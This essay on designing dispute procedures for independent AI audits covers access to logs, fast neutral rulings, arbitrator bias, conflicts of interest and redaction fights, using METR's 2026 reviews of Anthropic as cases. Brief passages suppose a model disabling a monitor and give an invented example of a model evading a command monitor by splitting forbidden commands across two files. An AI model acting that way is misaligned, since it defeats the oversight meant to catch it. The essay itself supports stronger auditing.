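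The rule about the boundary of a chemical site would help when the two sides can't agree on a form of provisional access. The developer could choose the form, as long as it allowed the auditor to answer its question. If the developer proposed nothing within a day, the auditor's version would apply. This would let the developer protect what it cares about most without using the choice to gain time. If the neutral missed the deadline for a ruling, the provisional access would continue but would not widen.

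### Access that nobody can take back

Developers have a serious objection to this approach because disclosing a secret can't be reversed the way a payment to a builder can. If the neutral decides after five days that the log was out of scope, the auditor will already have read it.

The objection is correct about full access, but delay can be irreversible too. Once the developer has released a model or deleted an old version, the auditor has lost the chance to test it beforehand, even if the auditor later wins the dispute. The contract's drafters therefore have to compare two irreversible losses. One is that two people bound by confidentiality, whom the developer approved in advance, learn something they should not have. The other is that the audit misses a fault that may affect a great many people. For an ordinary activity log, the first loss is usually much smaller.

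The contract can further reduce the risk of letting the auditor read a disputed log before the dispute is settled. Under the nuclear agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of sending it to the agency. The chemical weapons rules forbid inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. An AI auditor could agree to take no copies, leave its notes in the developer's building, and publish nothing from the log while the dispute is open. If the auditor lost, it would destroy the notes, and anyone who had read the log would take no part in the conclusions it bears on.

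Some of the harm would remain, because an auditor who has read how a developer trains its models might later work for a competitor, or advise one without realising that the advice draws on what they read. A developer could reasonably ask auditors who read about its most valuable methods not to work for a rival for a period afterwards. Small audit organisations may find that hard to accept, since their staff often move between them and the developers.

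For a few kinds of evidence, the developer should by default be allowed to withhold access until the neutral rules. A copy of a model's weights outside the company would be worth stealing. Showing legal advice to an outsider can destroy its protection in court, even if the outsider keeps it confidential. Export controls may forbid the developer to show certain material to a foreign national, and a contract can't override them. In these cases, the developer should preserve the evidence, and the neutral should rule within a day or two if possible.

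The contract should name each exception that lets a developer withhold material until there is a ruling. "Proprietary information" should not be one of them, because almost everything an auditor wants to see is proprietary, and a developer could use the phrase to make every request wait. If the developer claims that a log contains legal advice, the neutral could check that claim on the first day and release the pages not in question to the auditor while considering the rest.

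## Fairness in a fast procedure

A neutral adjudicator who has five days to rule on a disputed log will sometimes get it wrong, and the losing side will probably blame the short deadline. As in UK construction disputes, a mistake alone may not excuse the loser from complying, but a seriously unfair procedure may. An audit contract therefore has to save time without cutting steps needed for fairness.

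### Five parts of a fair hearing

Lawyers look for five things in a fair hearing: notice of the dispute, a chance to answer, a neutral decision-maker, reasons for the decision, and some form of review. The developer already gets some of these through its right to reply to draft findings, but the auditor makes the decision in that process. When a neutral third party decides instead, the auditor needs the same protections as the developer.

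| Part | In a dispute over a log | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The auditor names the log, the conclusion that depends on it and the order it wants | Half a day |
| Chance to answer | The developer replies once and attaches its evidence | Two days |
| Neutral decision-maker | The neutral declares any ties, and either side can object | An hour if both sides vetted the neutral before the audit, otherwise a week or more |
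| Reasons | The neutral writes a page on which fact or contract term settled the dispute | Half a day |
| Review | Someone else checks the ruling | Three days or more, but the audit loses none of them if the ruling applies in the meantime |

The notice, the answer and the written reasons take an estimated three working days or so, which leaves the neutral almost two of the five days to read the evidence. To stay within five days, the contract would have to rule out second replies, live witnesses and long submissions. It should still require written reasons, because a developer that knows why it lost a dispute over one log can hand over a similar log without another ruling.

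Secret evidence makes it harder to give both sides a chance to answer. If the developer shows the log only to the neutral, the auditor can't respond to what is in it. British courts have the same difficulty with intelligence material, so they use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue for a person who isn't allowed to see it. But once the advocates have read it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person, so they may never hear an innocent explanation. A better arrangement is possible in an audit, because the developer could approve one of the auditor's own staff in advance to read the log and argue about it before the neutral.

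### How much process a decision needs

The usual American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of written evidence, and Eldridge argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court disagreed. It held that due process is flexible and that the procedure a case needs depends on three factors:

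- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure gives the wrong answer, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

Eldridge could still have a hearing after the payments stopped, and the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that anyone who won at that stage got full back payment. But a dissenting justice pointed out that the Eldridge family had lost its home and furniture in the meantime, and back pay doesn't undo a foreclosure. Whether a mistake in an audit can be reversed also depends on what happens before somebody corrects it.

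The test binds governments, not private companies, but its three factors are a good guide for anyone drafting an audit contract. In a dispute over a log, the interests at stake are the developer's secrets and the auditor's conclusion. More process mainly takes more of the auditor's time. The risk of error is the hardest factor to estimate. In Eldridge's case, the two sides' figures for how often officials' decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

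### Five days or 28

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a five-day ruling is wrong 25% of the time and a 28-day ruling is wrong 10% of the time. If each day of delay does harm c and a wrong ruling does harm L, the average harm is 5c + 0.25L for the fast ruling and 28c + 0.10L for the slow one. The fast ruling is better when 0.15L is less than 23c, or when L is below about 153c. The two sides should therefore accept the extra mistakes unless one mistake does as much harm as about five months of delay.

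Brundage and colleagues estimate a range for level 1 audits that includes $420,000. At that price, a six-week audit costs $10,000 a day. If the dispute stops all the work, the fast ruling is better unless a mistake would cost more than about $1.5 million. If it stops only a sixth of the work, the threshold falls to about $256,000. An auditor that can work around the missing log therefore has more reason to wait for a careful ruling.

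The answer depends heavily on the error rates. If the five-day ruling were wrong 15% of the time, it would be the better choice whenever a mistake did less harm than 460 days of delay. At a 40% error rate, the limit would be 77 days. Drafters won't know the true rates at first, but they could estimate them by having a second neutral re-decide a sample of old disputes without a deadline.

L can be very large when a mistake is irreversible, either because it discloses something like the model's weights or because it keeps the auditor from finding a dangerous fault before release.

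Waiting can prevent a wrongful disclosure, but it may not prevent a missed danger. If the developer plans to release the model in 12 days, a ruling on day 28 has the same effect as a refusal. In that case, the extra care has to come from adding neutrals rather than days. If three neutrals each have a 25% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong about 16% of the time. This achieves most of the reduction in error that a 28-day ruling would, with its 10% error rate, and costs two more fees. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

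### Separate tracks

A contract could therefore send disputes down two tracks, depending on whether a later ruling could repair a mistake.

| Order | Could a later ruling repair a mistake? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a log or an old model version | Yes | One neutral, five days, effective at once |
| Rerun a test | Yes, apart from the computing time | One neutral, five days, effective at once |
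| Let two vetted auditors read an ordinary log in a secure room | Mostly | One neutral, five days, effective at once |
| Uphold a refusal with weeks of the audit left and the log preserved | Yes | One neutral, five days, effective at once |
| Uphold a refusal just before a release | Only if the release waits | Three neutrals, before the release |
| Hand over weights or publish a method of attack | No | Three neutrals, effective only after a review |

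On the faster track, the losing party can ask for a review but has to comply in the meantime. But when an order would disclose something irreversibly, the developer should get two working days to ask for a review before complying. The table sorts orders by their consequences, so the same refusal can move from one track to the other as a release approaches.

The 153-day calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a neutral deciding on provisional access can weigh them separately. Let D be the harm from a wrongful disclosure and M the harm from a fault missed because access was wrongly refused. Ordering access does less harm on average when the chance that the auditor is entitled to it exceeds D/(D + M). If M is three times D, any chance above 25% is enough, but if D is nine times M, the chance must be above 90%.

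A developer could fairly object to the 25% figure, because three times in four it would have to show the auditor something it had a right to withhold. The calculation should therefore apply only to temporary access in a restricted form. For a final ruling on what the contract says, the neutral should choose the better reading.

### Do repeat players win?

A review can correct an honest mistake, but it does little good if the reviewer and the neutral both favour the developer. Much of the evidence on whether arbitrators favour one side comes from employment cases in the United States, where an employer may go to arbitration dozens of times and an employee usually goes once. Amsler (1997), in *Employment Arbitration*, examined the effect of these "repeat players" in a sample of 270 awards.

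*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covers 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007 under procedures that employers had written. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that arbitrators decided, where a win means any award of damages.

| Cases decided | Employees won |
|---|---|
| Employer appears once in the data | 31.6% |
| Employer appears more than once | 16.9% |
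| The same employer and arbitrator appear together more than once | 12.0% |

The gap between occasional and frequent employers may have innocent causes. As Colvin acknowledges, large employers can afford better lawyers and may treat their staff more fairly. They may also settle strong complaints internally, so that mostly weak ones reach an arbitrator. These causes are less able to explain the gap between familiar and unfamiliar arbitrators. In cases against frequent employers, employees won 18.6% of the time when the employer and arbitrator were paired only once, and 12.0% when they were paired more than once. Either some arbitrators favour employers that might choose them again, or experienced employers know which arbitrators to choose. Colvin's data can't separate these two explanations, but either would put employees at a disadvantage. *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the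 United States* (Colvin and Gough, 2015) found the same pattern in 2,802 awards.

Stephen Ware, a legal scholar who defends arbitration, argues that companies that often go to court may have as large an advantage there as repeat players have in arbitration. When Horton and Chandrasekher reported a repeat-player effect in about 5,000 consumer cases, Consumer Finance Monitor's *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015) objected that earlier researchers, including the federal consumer finance regulator, had not found one. Chandrasekher and Horton later conceded part of the defenders' argument. Their *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (2019) examined 4,570 consumer awards and concluded that frequent winners probably succeed more because of what kind of company they are than because of their experience of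 arbitration.

In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied roughly 5,000 disputes between customers and their financial advisers. The industry's regulator gives both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some of the names. For many cases the researchers could see the whole list, so they could compare arbitrators who were available for the same dispute. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be picked than those who tended to favour customers. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards $33,600 less in a median case.

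They then modeled how arbitrators respond. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties pick them, and companies know their records better than customers do, so all arbitrators have a reason to lean towards the companies. In the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40% of that increase comes from the whole pool leaning less towards companies, a lean that even a well-informed customer couldn't avoid by choosing carefully. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut awards by $45,000, because they would compete harder for the work. The dollar figures depend on the model, but the 50% comes from actual choices.

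An AI auditor is better placed than a customer with a single complaint. It can hire a specialist lawyer, which reduced the companies' advantage in Egan and colleagues' data, and it may work with several developers. When both sides know the arbitrators equally well, each rejects those who favour the other, and competition for appointments pushes arbitrators towards the middle. But OpenAI, with four outside assessors, would see the rulings in all its disputes, while each assessor might see only its own. Over a few years, OpenAI would learn far more than any assessor about how each arbitrator decides.

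### Who appoints and who pays

The simplest protection is to choose the neutral by lot. Before the audit, each side could review a list of candidates and remove anyone it reasonably objects to. When a dispute arises, an outside body would draw a name from those remaining. The developer would still have some influence over the list, but it couldn't pick a sympathetic neutral for the dispute it most wanted to win.

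The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It could do the same for neutrals. Until such a body exists, an established arbitration institution could keep the list of neutrals and draw names from it.

Developers currently choose their own auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Supporters of private auditing reply that a government could license auditors and withdraw the licences of lenient ones. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to do this would have little need for private auditors.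 That goes too far, since a licensing body could check auditors' finances and reopen a few audits a year even if it couldn't do every audit itself.

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay for it. An insurer would have a strong reason to ask for missing logs, but its financial stake would make it a poor neutral decision-maker. After selling a policy, it might prefer that a damaging finding stayed private. Weil also accepts that insurance would do little about the most extreme catastrophes, since the losses would bankrupt the insurer.

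Paying neutrals raises a similar problem. If the parties split the fee equally, a small non-profit might drop a good complaint to save money. If the developer pays the whole fee, as employers did in 97% of Colvin's cases, the neutral may want to please it. The developer could instead pay into a fund that the appointing institution controls. The fund would pay each neutral a fixed yearly retainer, with little or nothing extra per case, so that neutrals gain little from being popular with the parties.

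In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) modelled how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. Rewarding them mainly for catching unsafe companies backfires, because companies behave well when they see that their auditor is good, so good auditors catch little and earn little. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor except those who are found to have missed something they should have caught. A similar rule would suit neutrals. The fund would pay them whichever side won, and the institution would drop a neutral only if a review found a serious lapse. Somebody would have to carry out the reviews, and Bova et al. warn that their scheme also needs a government able to monitor the market closely.

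Training can bias neutrals even when their pay doesn't. Talesh and Alter (2020) compared two arbitration systems and found that the way a system trains its arbitrators can bring managers' values into its hearings. Neutrals in AI disputes will need to learn how training runs and monitoring systems work, and developers' staff know the most about these subjects. The institution should have auditors and academics teach part of the course so that neutrals don't hear only the developers' views.

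### Ties in a small field

Drawing names by lot works only if enough people on the list are independent, and few people understand frontier AI without having worked for a developer, an audit organisation or one of their funders. The rules auditors have written for themselves show how hard it is to define independence here.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the links among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter on embedding. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member and former chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Under its own policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if it published a conflict in full.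 Bak-Coleman suggests that most people would have less trust if the companies were BP and Shell. The links don't prove that anyone changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is with the structure, not with anyone's intentions. But a developer that loses a ruling could use the same links to attack the neutral.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard of December 2025 includes conflict-of-interest rules, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that they leave large gaps. The standard's checklist covers staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not staff who recently did or are about to. METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond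 what the checklist required. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

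The AI Evaluator Forum describes its rules as an incomplete minimum and says that far more work is needed. In its letter, it says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that evaluators would keep even if they reached an unwelcome conclusion. The Forum is right that a ban on everyone with a past tie would leave few people able to do the work, but a disclosure form should still cover past jobs and current job talks, and the Forum could easily add both.

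Neutrals need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than auditors, because a single neutral can settle a dispute and the loser has to comply. They can also meet stricter rules, because the person who decides doesn't have to know the most about AI. Two American heart associations let an expert with a tie to a relevant company join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, in an AI audit, a retired judge with no connection to the industry could decide what a contract means, with advice from an engineer who has disclosed a past job at a developer. Both sides should see the engineer's advice and have a few hours to answer it, or the engineer would in effect decide the dispute.

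Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports a proposal for AI auditing in general. It combines accreditation and independence rules with committees that help engineers, lawyers and directors understand one another. A panel with a lawyer and an engineer would serve the same purpose in a dispute.

A small pool of neutrals also causes delay. Colvin notes that arbitration between unions and employers often takes close to a year because both sides accept only a few experienced arbitrators. Suppose each neutral on a list has a one in four chance of being free in a given week. The chance that none of them can start is then 42% with a list of three and 10% with a list of eight. Meeting a five-day deadline therefore requires a list of about eight people, or a smaller group on a retainer that obliges them to be available.

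### Private hearings

Arbitrators and adjudicators usually work in private, and an AI developer would be very unlikely to agree to a public hearing, because discussing a log in public could reveal how the company trains its models or how to get past its safeguards. Privacy can also help the auditor, because a developer may admit a fault in private that it would deny in front of reporters.

But confidentiality can also hide a danger from the people it threatens. If a developer withholds evidence about the same safeguard from three auditors and settles each dispute confidentially, the auditors may not learn about one another's disputes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and secret settlements would be one way for that to happen.

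Privacy also makes biased neutrals harder to detect. Colvin could study employment arbitration only because California requires arbitration providers to publish the names of the employer and arbitrator, the dates, the amounts claimed and awarded, and the fees. The law overrides contracts that would keep this information secret, but it doesn't require providers to publish the employee's name or the arbitrator's full decision.

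AI audit contracts could require a similar public register that lists each dispute's developer, auditor, neutral, type of evidence, dates and result, and whether the loser complied. It should include settled disputes, or a developer could keep its worst cases off the register by settling them. The entries don't need to reveal what a log contains. If knowing that a dispute exists would point attackers to an unfixed flaw, the institution could withhold the entry until a set date. It could also let every auditor and developer on its list read the neutrals' reasons, with secrets removed. OpenAI would then no longer be the only party to have seen all the rulings in its own disputes.

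The register would take years to expose a biased neutral. If a developer won seven of its first ten disputes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 35% to 93%. Colvin had more than a thousand decisions to compare. Until AI disputes are that common, protection against bias will have to come mainly from the rules on appointment, pay and ties.

Neutrals also need a rule for dangers they discover by accident. Suppose a neutral reads a log to decide whether it is in scope, rules that it is not, and notices that the model disabled a monitor. A strict duty of confidentiality would prevent the neutral from telling anyone. The contract should let the neutral rule for the developer on scope and still report the incident the same day to the board committee that oversees safety, and to a regulator if the law provides for such reports. The auditor would still not see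 the log, but the developer's directors could not later deny that they had been told about the incident.

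## Disputes over redactions and publication

When a neutral restores a redacted passage, everyone can read it, including rival developers and people who want to misuse the model, whereas an order granting access to a disputed log lets only one or two auditors read it. Publication also can't be undone. A wrongful redaction is easier to correct because the auditor can publish the passage later, but by then the developer may have released the model it was about.

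Disputes over redactions are hardest to resolve when the evidence for a finding is also a company secret. For example, an auditor may conclude that a developer's models are improving faster than the company admits, and the proof may be a chart of how much each new training method helped, which competitors would want to see. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of AI companies' past dealings said this overlap between evidence and secrets can lead to arguments and redactions.

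These disputes are easier in one respect than disputes over access, because the auditor has already read the passage. Both sides can therefore argue about it in full before a neutral third party, which they can't do when only the developer has seen a log.

### Four powers over a report

A contract can allow the developer to review the auditor's report before publication, request redactions, delay publication, or refuse it altogether. Review alone is harmless and often useful. Redaction requests and delays can have the same effect as a refusal if the auditor can't turn down the requests or the delay has no end date.

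OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and the extracts set no deadline for OpenAI to respond. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal.

The extracts also classed everything an unreleased model produced as confidential, so a tester who found a fault before release needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public about it in time. The terms of the contract were confidential too, so testers couldn't freely explain what they had agreed to. OpenAI did approve reports by METR, Apollo and others.

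A broad enough power to redact can also amount to a refusal to publish. An audit relies on non-public information by definition, so a developer that may remove "any non-public information" can remove a report's evidence while leaving its conclusions unchanged.

### Public promises and private terms

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. They also said the talks had been changing quickly, so some of the demands may since have been dropped.

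The companies could keep both promises and still decide which evidence an auditor may publish to support its conclusions, even if the auditor has complete freedom over the conclusions themselves.

One of Reuters' sources said the companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. The bar is reasonable for individuals, but applied to whole organisations it would have kept METR from assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others could take its place. Observers might prevent leaks, but they would also learn what the auditor suspected before it had finished investigating.

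Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic described its own terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under these terms.

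OpenAI's terms with Apollo let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This is the right rule, though someone has to apply it. OpenAI must also attest to staff statements that Apollo can't prove independently. This has some value for readers, because a company is more careful with a statement it has to stand behind than an engineer is in casual conversation. But if OpenAI doesn't respond to a proposed statement within three working days, the contract should treat its silence as a refusal.

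Transluce apparently doesn't have to accept every redaction, since OpenAI can only "request" them and disagreements go up its escalation path. The rule for internal-only models is stricter. Transluce can't publish results about them, although its staff will have access to at least one.

This ban goes further than secrecy requires. Companies use their newest models internally for months, partly to build the next ones, so the public has good reason to ask about them. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an auditor can publish useful results about unreleased models without revealing how they were made.

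### METR's review of 20 October

METR published two rounds of reviews of Anthropic that autumn, under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

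They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They had also read examples in the internal version that the public version left out, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and points of clarification and method during Anthropic's review of the text, but no conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since the review was unflattering. But METR knew about the veto while writing, and an auditor in that position may leave out a passage it expects to lose, which a record of redactions wouldn't show.

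The missing examples are a different problem because Anthropic had left them out of its own report, so METR could tell readers only how they had affected its judgement. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion, but it did not cover whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence. Readers can't ask why a company left something out of its own report if the company doesn't mark the omission.

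### METR's assessment of 5 November

The November work, which examined how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, was much more detailed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

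METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A table lists what METR could not describe, which Bot Mutiny summarises as key intermediate measures, estimates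 of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions matter because the public evidence is imprecise. On METR's main published measure, which combines scores from many benchmarks, progress had sped up 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that Anthropic's pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

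METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR's team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. This disagreement made the redactions a greater loss to readers, because outside researchers can contribute most by examining evidence that experts interpret differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

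METR also disagreed openly with Anthropic about how to describe the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

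The gap of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

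Anthropic let METR publish the embarrassing comparison between the public and private wording, so as far as the visible record shows, it kept its promise not to suppress findings for being unfavourable. But it dropped one check midway, before there was a finding to suppress. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A developer that ends an inquiry early has no finding to redact, so an auditor's list of redactions should also include cancelled work.

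Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had a full veto. It removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, even though its formal right to redact was narrower. This is probably because the November assessment contained more secret material. It drew on eleven weeks of internal data, while the October review was based on a single document. If so, disputes over redactions will become more frequent as auditors get deeper access, even at companies that behave well.

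METR also observed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That is a good reason to let others besides the auditor object to redactions.

### Should readers see the evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even a trustworthy auditor's verdict is not enough. Nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors' judgements are too uncertain to take on trust. Cotra says published evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety practices, which are legally and socially awkward to share privately with competitors. It also lets outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, examine the evidence, and lets readers tell a good auditor from a lenient one.

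Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which METR described its methods but kept its prompts private. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. Incident reports have an advantage, though, because they mostly describe things that went wrong, which rivals gain little from copying.

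Anthropic's redactions in November concerned how its research succeeds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research, according to Brinsa. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk of speeding up competitors is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because anyone who worries about the speed of AI development should not want every lab to learn the fastest lab's methods.

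The argument is stronger for some of the withheld material than for the rest. An account of which algorithms helped, and by how much, could plainly speed up a rival. A rounded figure for overall algorithmic progress would reveal much less, and might let readers rule out 1.1 or 2.9. Even a rounded figure might have given something away, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how much needed to be redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

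A dispute like this rarely has to end in all or nothing. Take an invented finding about a monitor that is supposed to stop forbidden commands:

| Version of the passage | What readers can judge | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed 37 of 1,000 forbidden commands, each time because the model had split the command across two files | How often the monitor fails, and why | An attacker |
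| The monitor missed 37 of 1,000 forbidden commands | How often it fails | Hardly anyone |
| The monitor missed some forbidden commands | That it can fail | Hardly anyone |
| Passage removed; the conclusion about monitoring depends on it | That evidence exists | Nobody |

The second version is usually the best to publish until the developer fixes the fault. A developer that asks for the third version should have to explain what harm publishing the number would cause.

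### Reading the secret in private

Courts have long had to decide whether a document is secret without revealing it. The simplest method is for the judge to read it in private. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a person who is refused a government record can sue, and the judge may read the record this way before ruling. The agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret part. It must also mark how much it removed and under which legal exemption, at the place of the deletion where possible, unless the mark itself would do harm.

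In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required the government to itemise what it was withholding and justify each item, because judges don't have time to read everything and the person suing can't argue about a document they haven't seen. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. An auditor doesn't need one to find out what the developer wants to hide, but a neutral would work much faster with one. A developer that has to write a reason for every deletion is also likely to ask for fewer.

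An audit contract should require the developer to name the harm that disclosure would cause, rather than copy the Act's test for business secrets. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information can count as confidential under the Act if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Nearly everything inside an AI company would meet the first condition.

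A US court can appoint a special master, often a retired judge, to review material when there is too much for a judge to read. After federal agents searched the premises of Michael Cohen, then Donald Trump's lawyer, in April 2018, a former judge went through millions of seized files to find those protected by legal privilege. The review took about four months, and only a few thousand files were privileged. Prosecutors received cleared files during the review.

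The process worked less well when a court appointed a special master in September 2022 to review documents from Trump's home in Florida. The court barred investigators from using most of the documents until the review was over, and an appeals court ended the review in December, before it was finished. Much of the difference comes from whether undisputed material can be released while the parties argue about the rest.

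AI auditing already has something close to a special master's review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the text left out of the public version. It assessed five redactions, each marked with a footnote, against four criteria, including their scope and whether the missing text was material. METR could be fairly detached because the redactions were to Anthropic's report, not its own. For the November assessment, someone other than METR would have had to review the redactions.

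The EU's Digital Services Act has a procedure for a similar conflict. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A platform has 15 days to object that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and its objection must propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The Act's recitals add that commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that the research needs.

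The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, let a platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision seek mediation with the regulator at the platform's expense. The researcher who needs the data is not a party to the mediation, and the stages before it can already take 30 days. The duty to propose an alternative is well worth borrowing for redactions, since a developer that wanted a figure removed would have to suggest, for example, replacing it with a range. Mediation is less useful, except to help the two sides agree on wording.

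### Ten working days to publication

An audit contract could combine the best of these measures. The developer would receive the text ten working days before a fixed publication date, and the two sides would already have chosen and vetted a neutral reader.

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 | The developer lists each passage it wants removed, the harm that publication would cause, and substitute wording |
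| 4 | The auditor accepts or contests each request |
| 7 | The neutral reads the contested passages in private and keeps, replaces or removes each one |
| 9 | The developer's time to ask for a review of any restored passage runs out |
| 10 | The auditor publishes the report, with a marker wherever text is missing |

The auditor can publish any passage that the developer doesn't list by the third day. The developer bears the consequences of missing this deadline, which is fair because it has had the text and knows its own secrets. If the neutral is late, the disputed passage should stay out for now, since nobody can undo its publication. The rest of the report still comes out on the tenth day, and the auditor adds the passage later if the neutral restores it.

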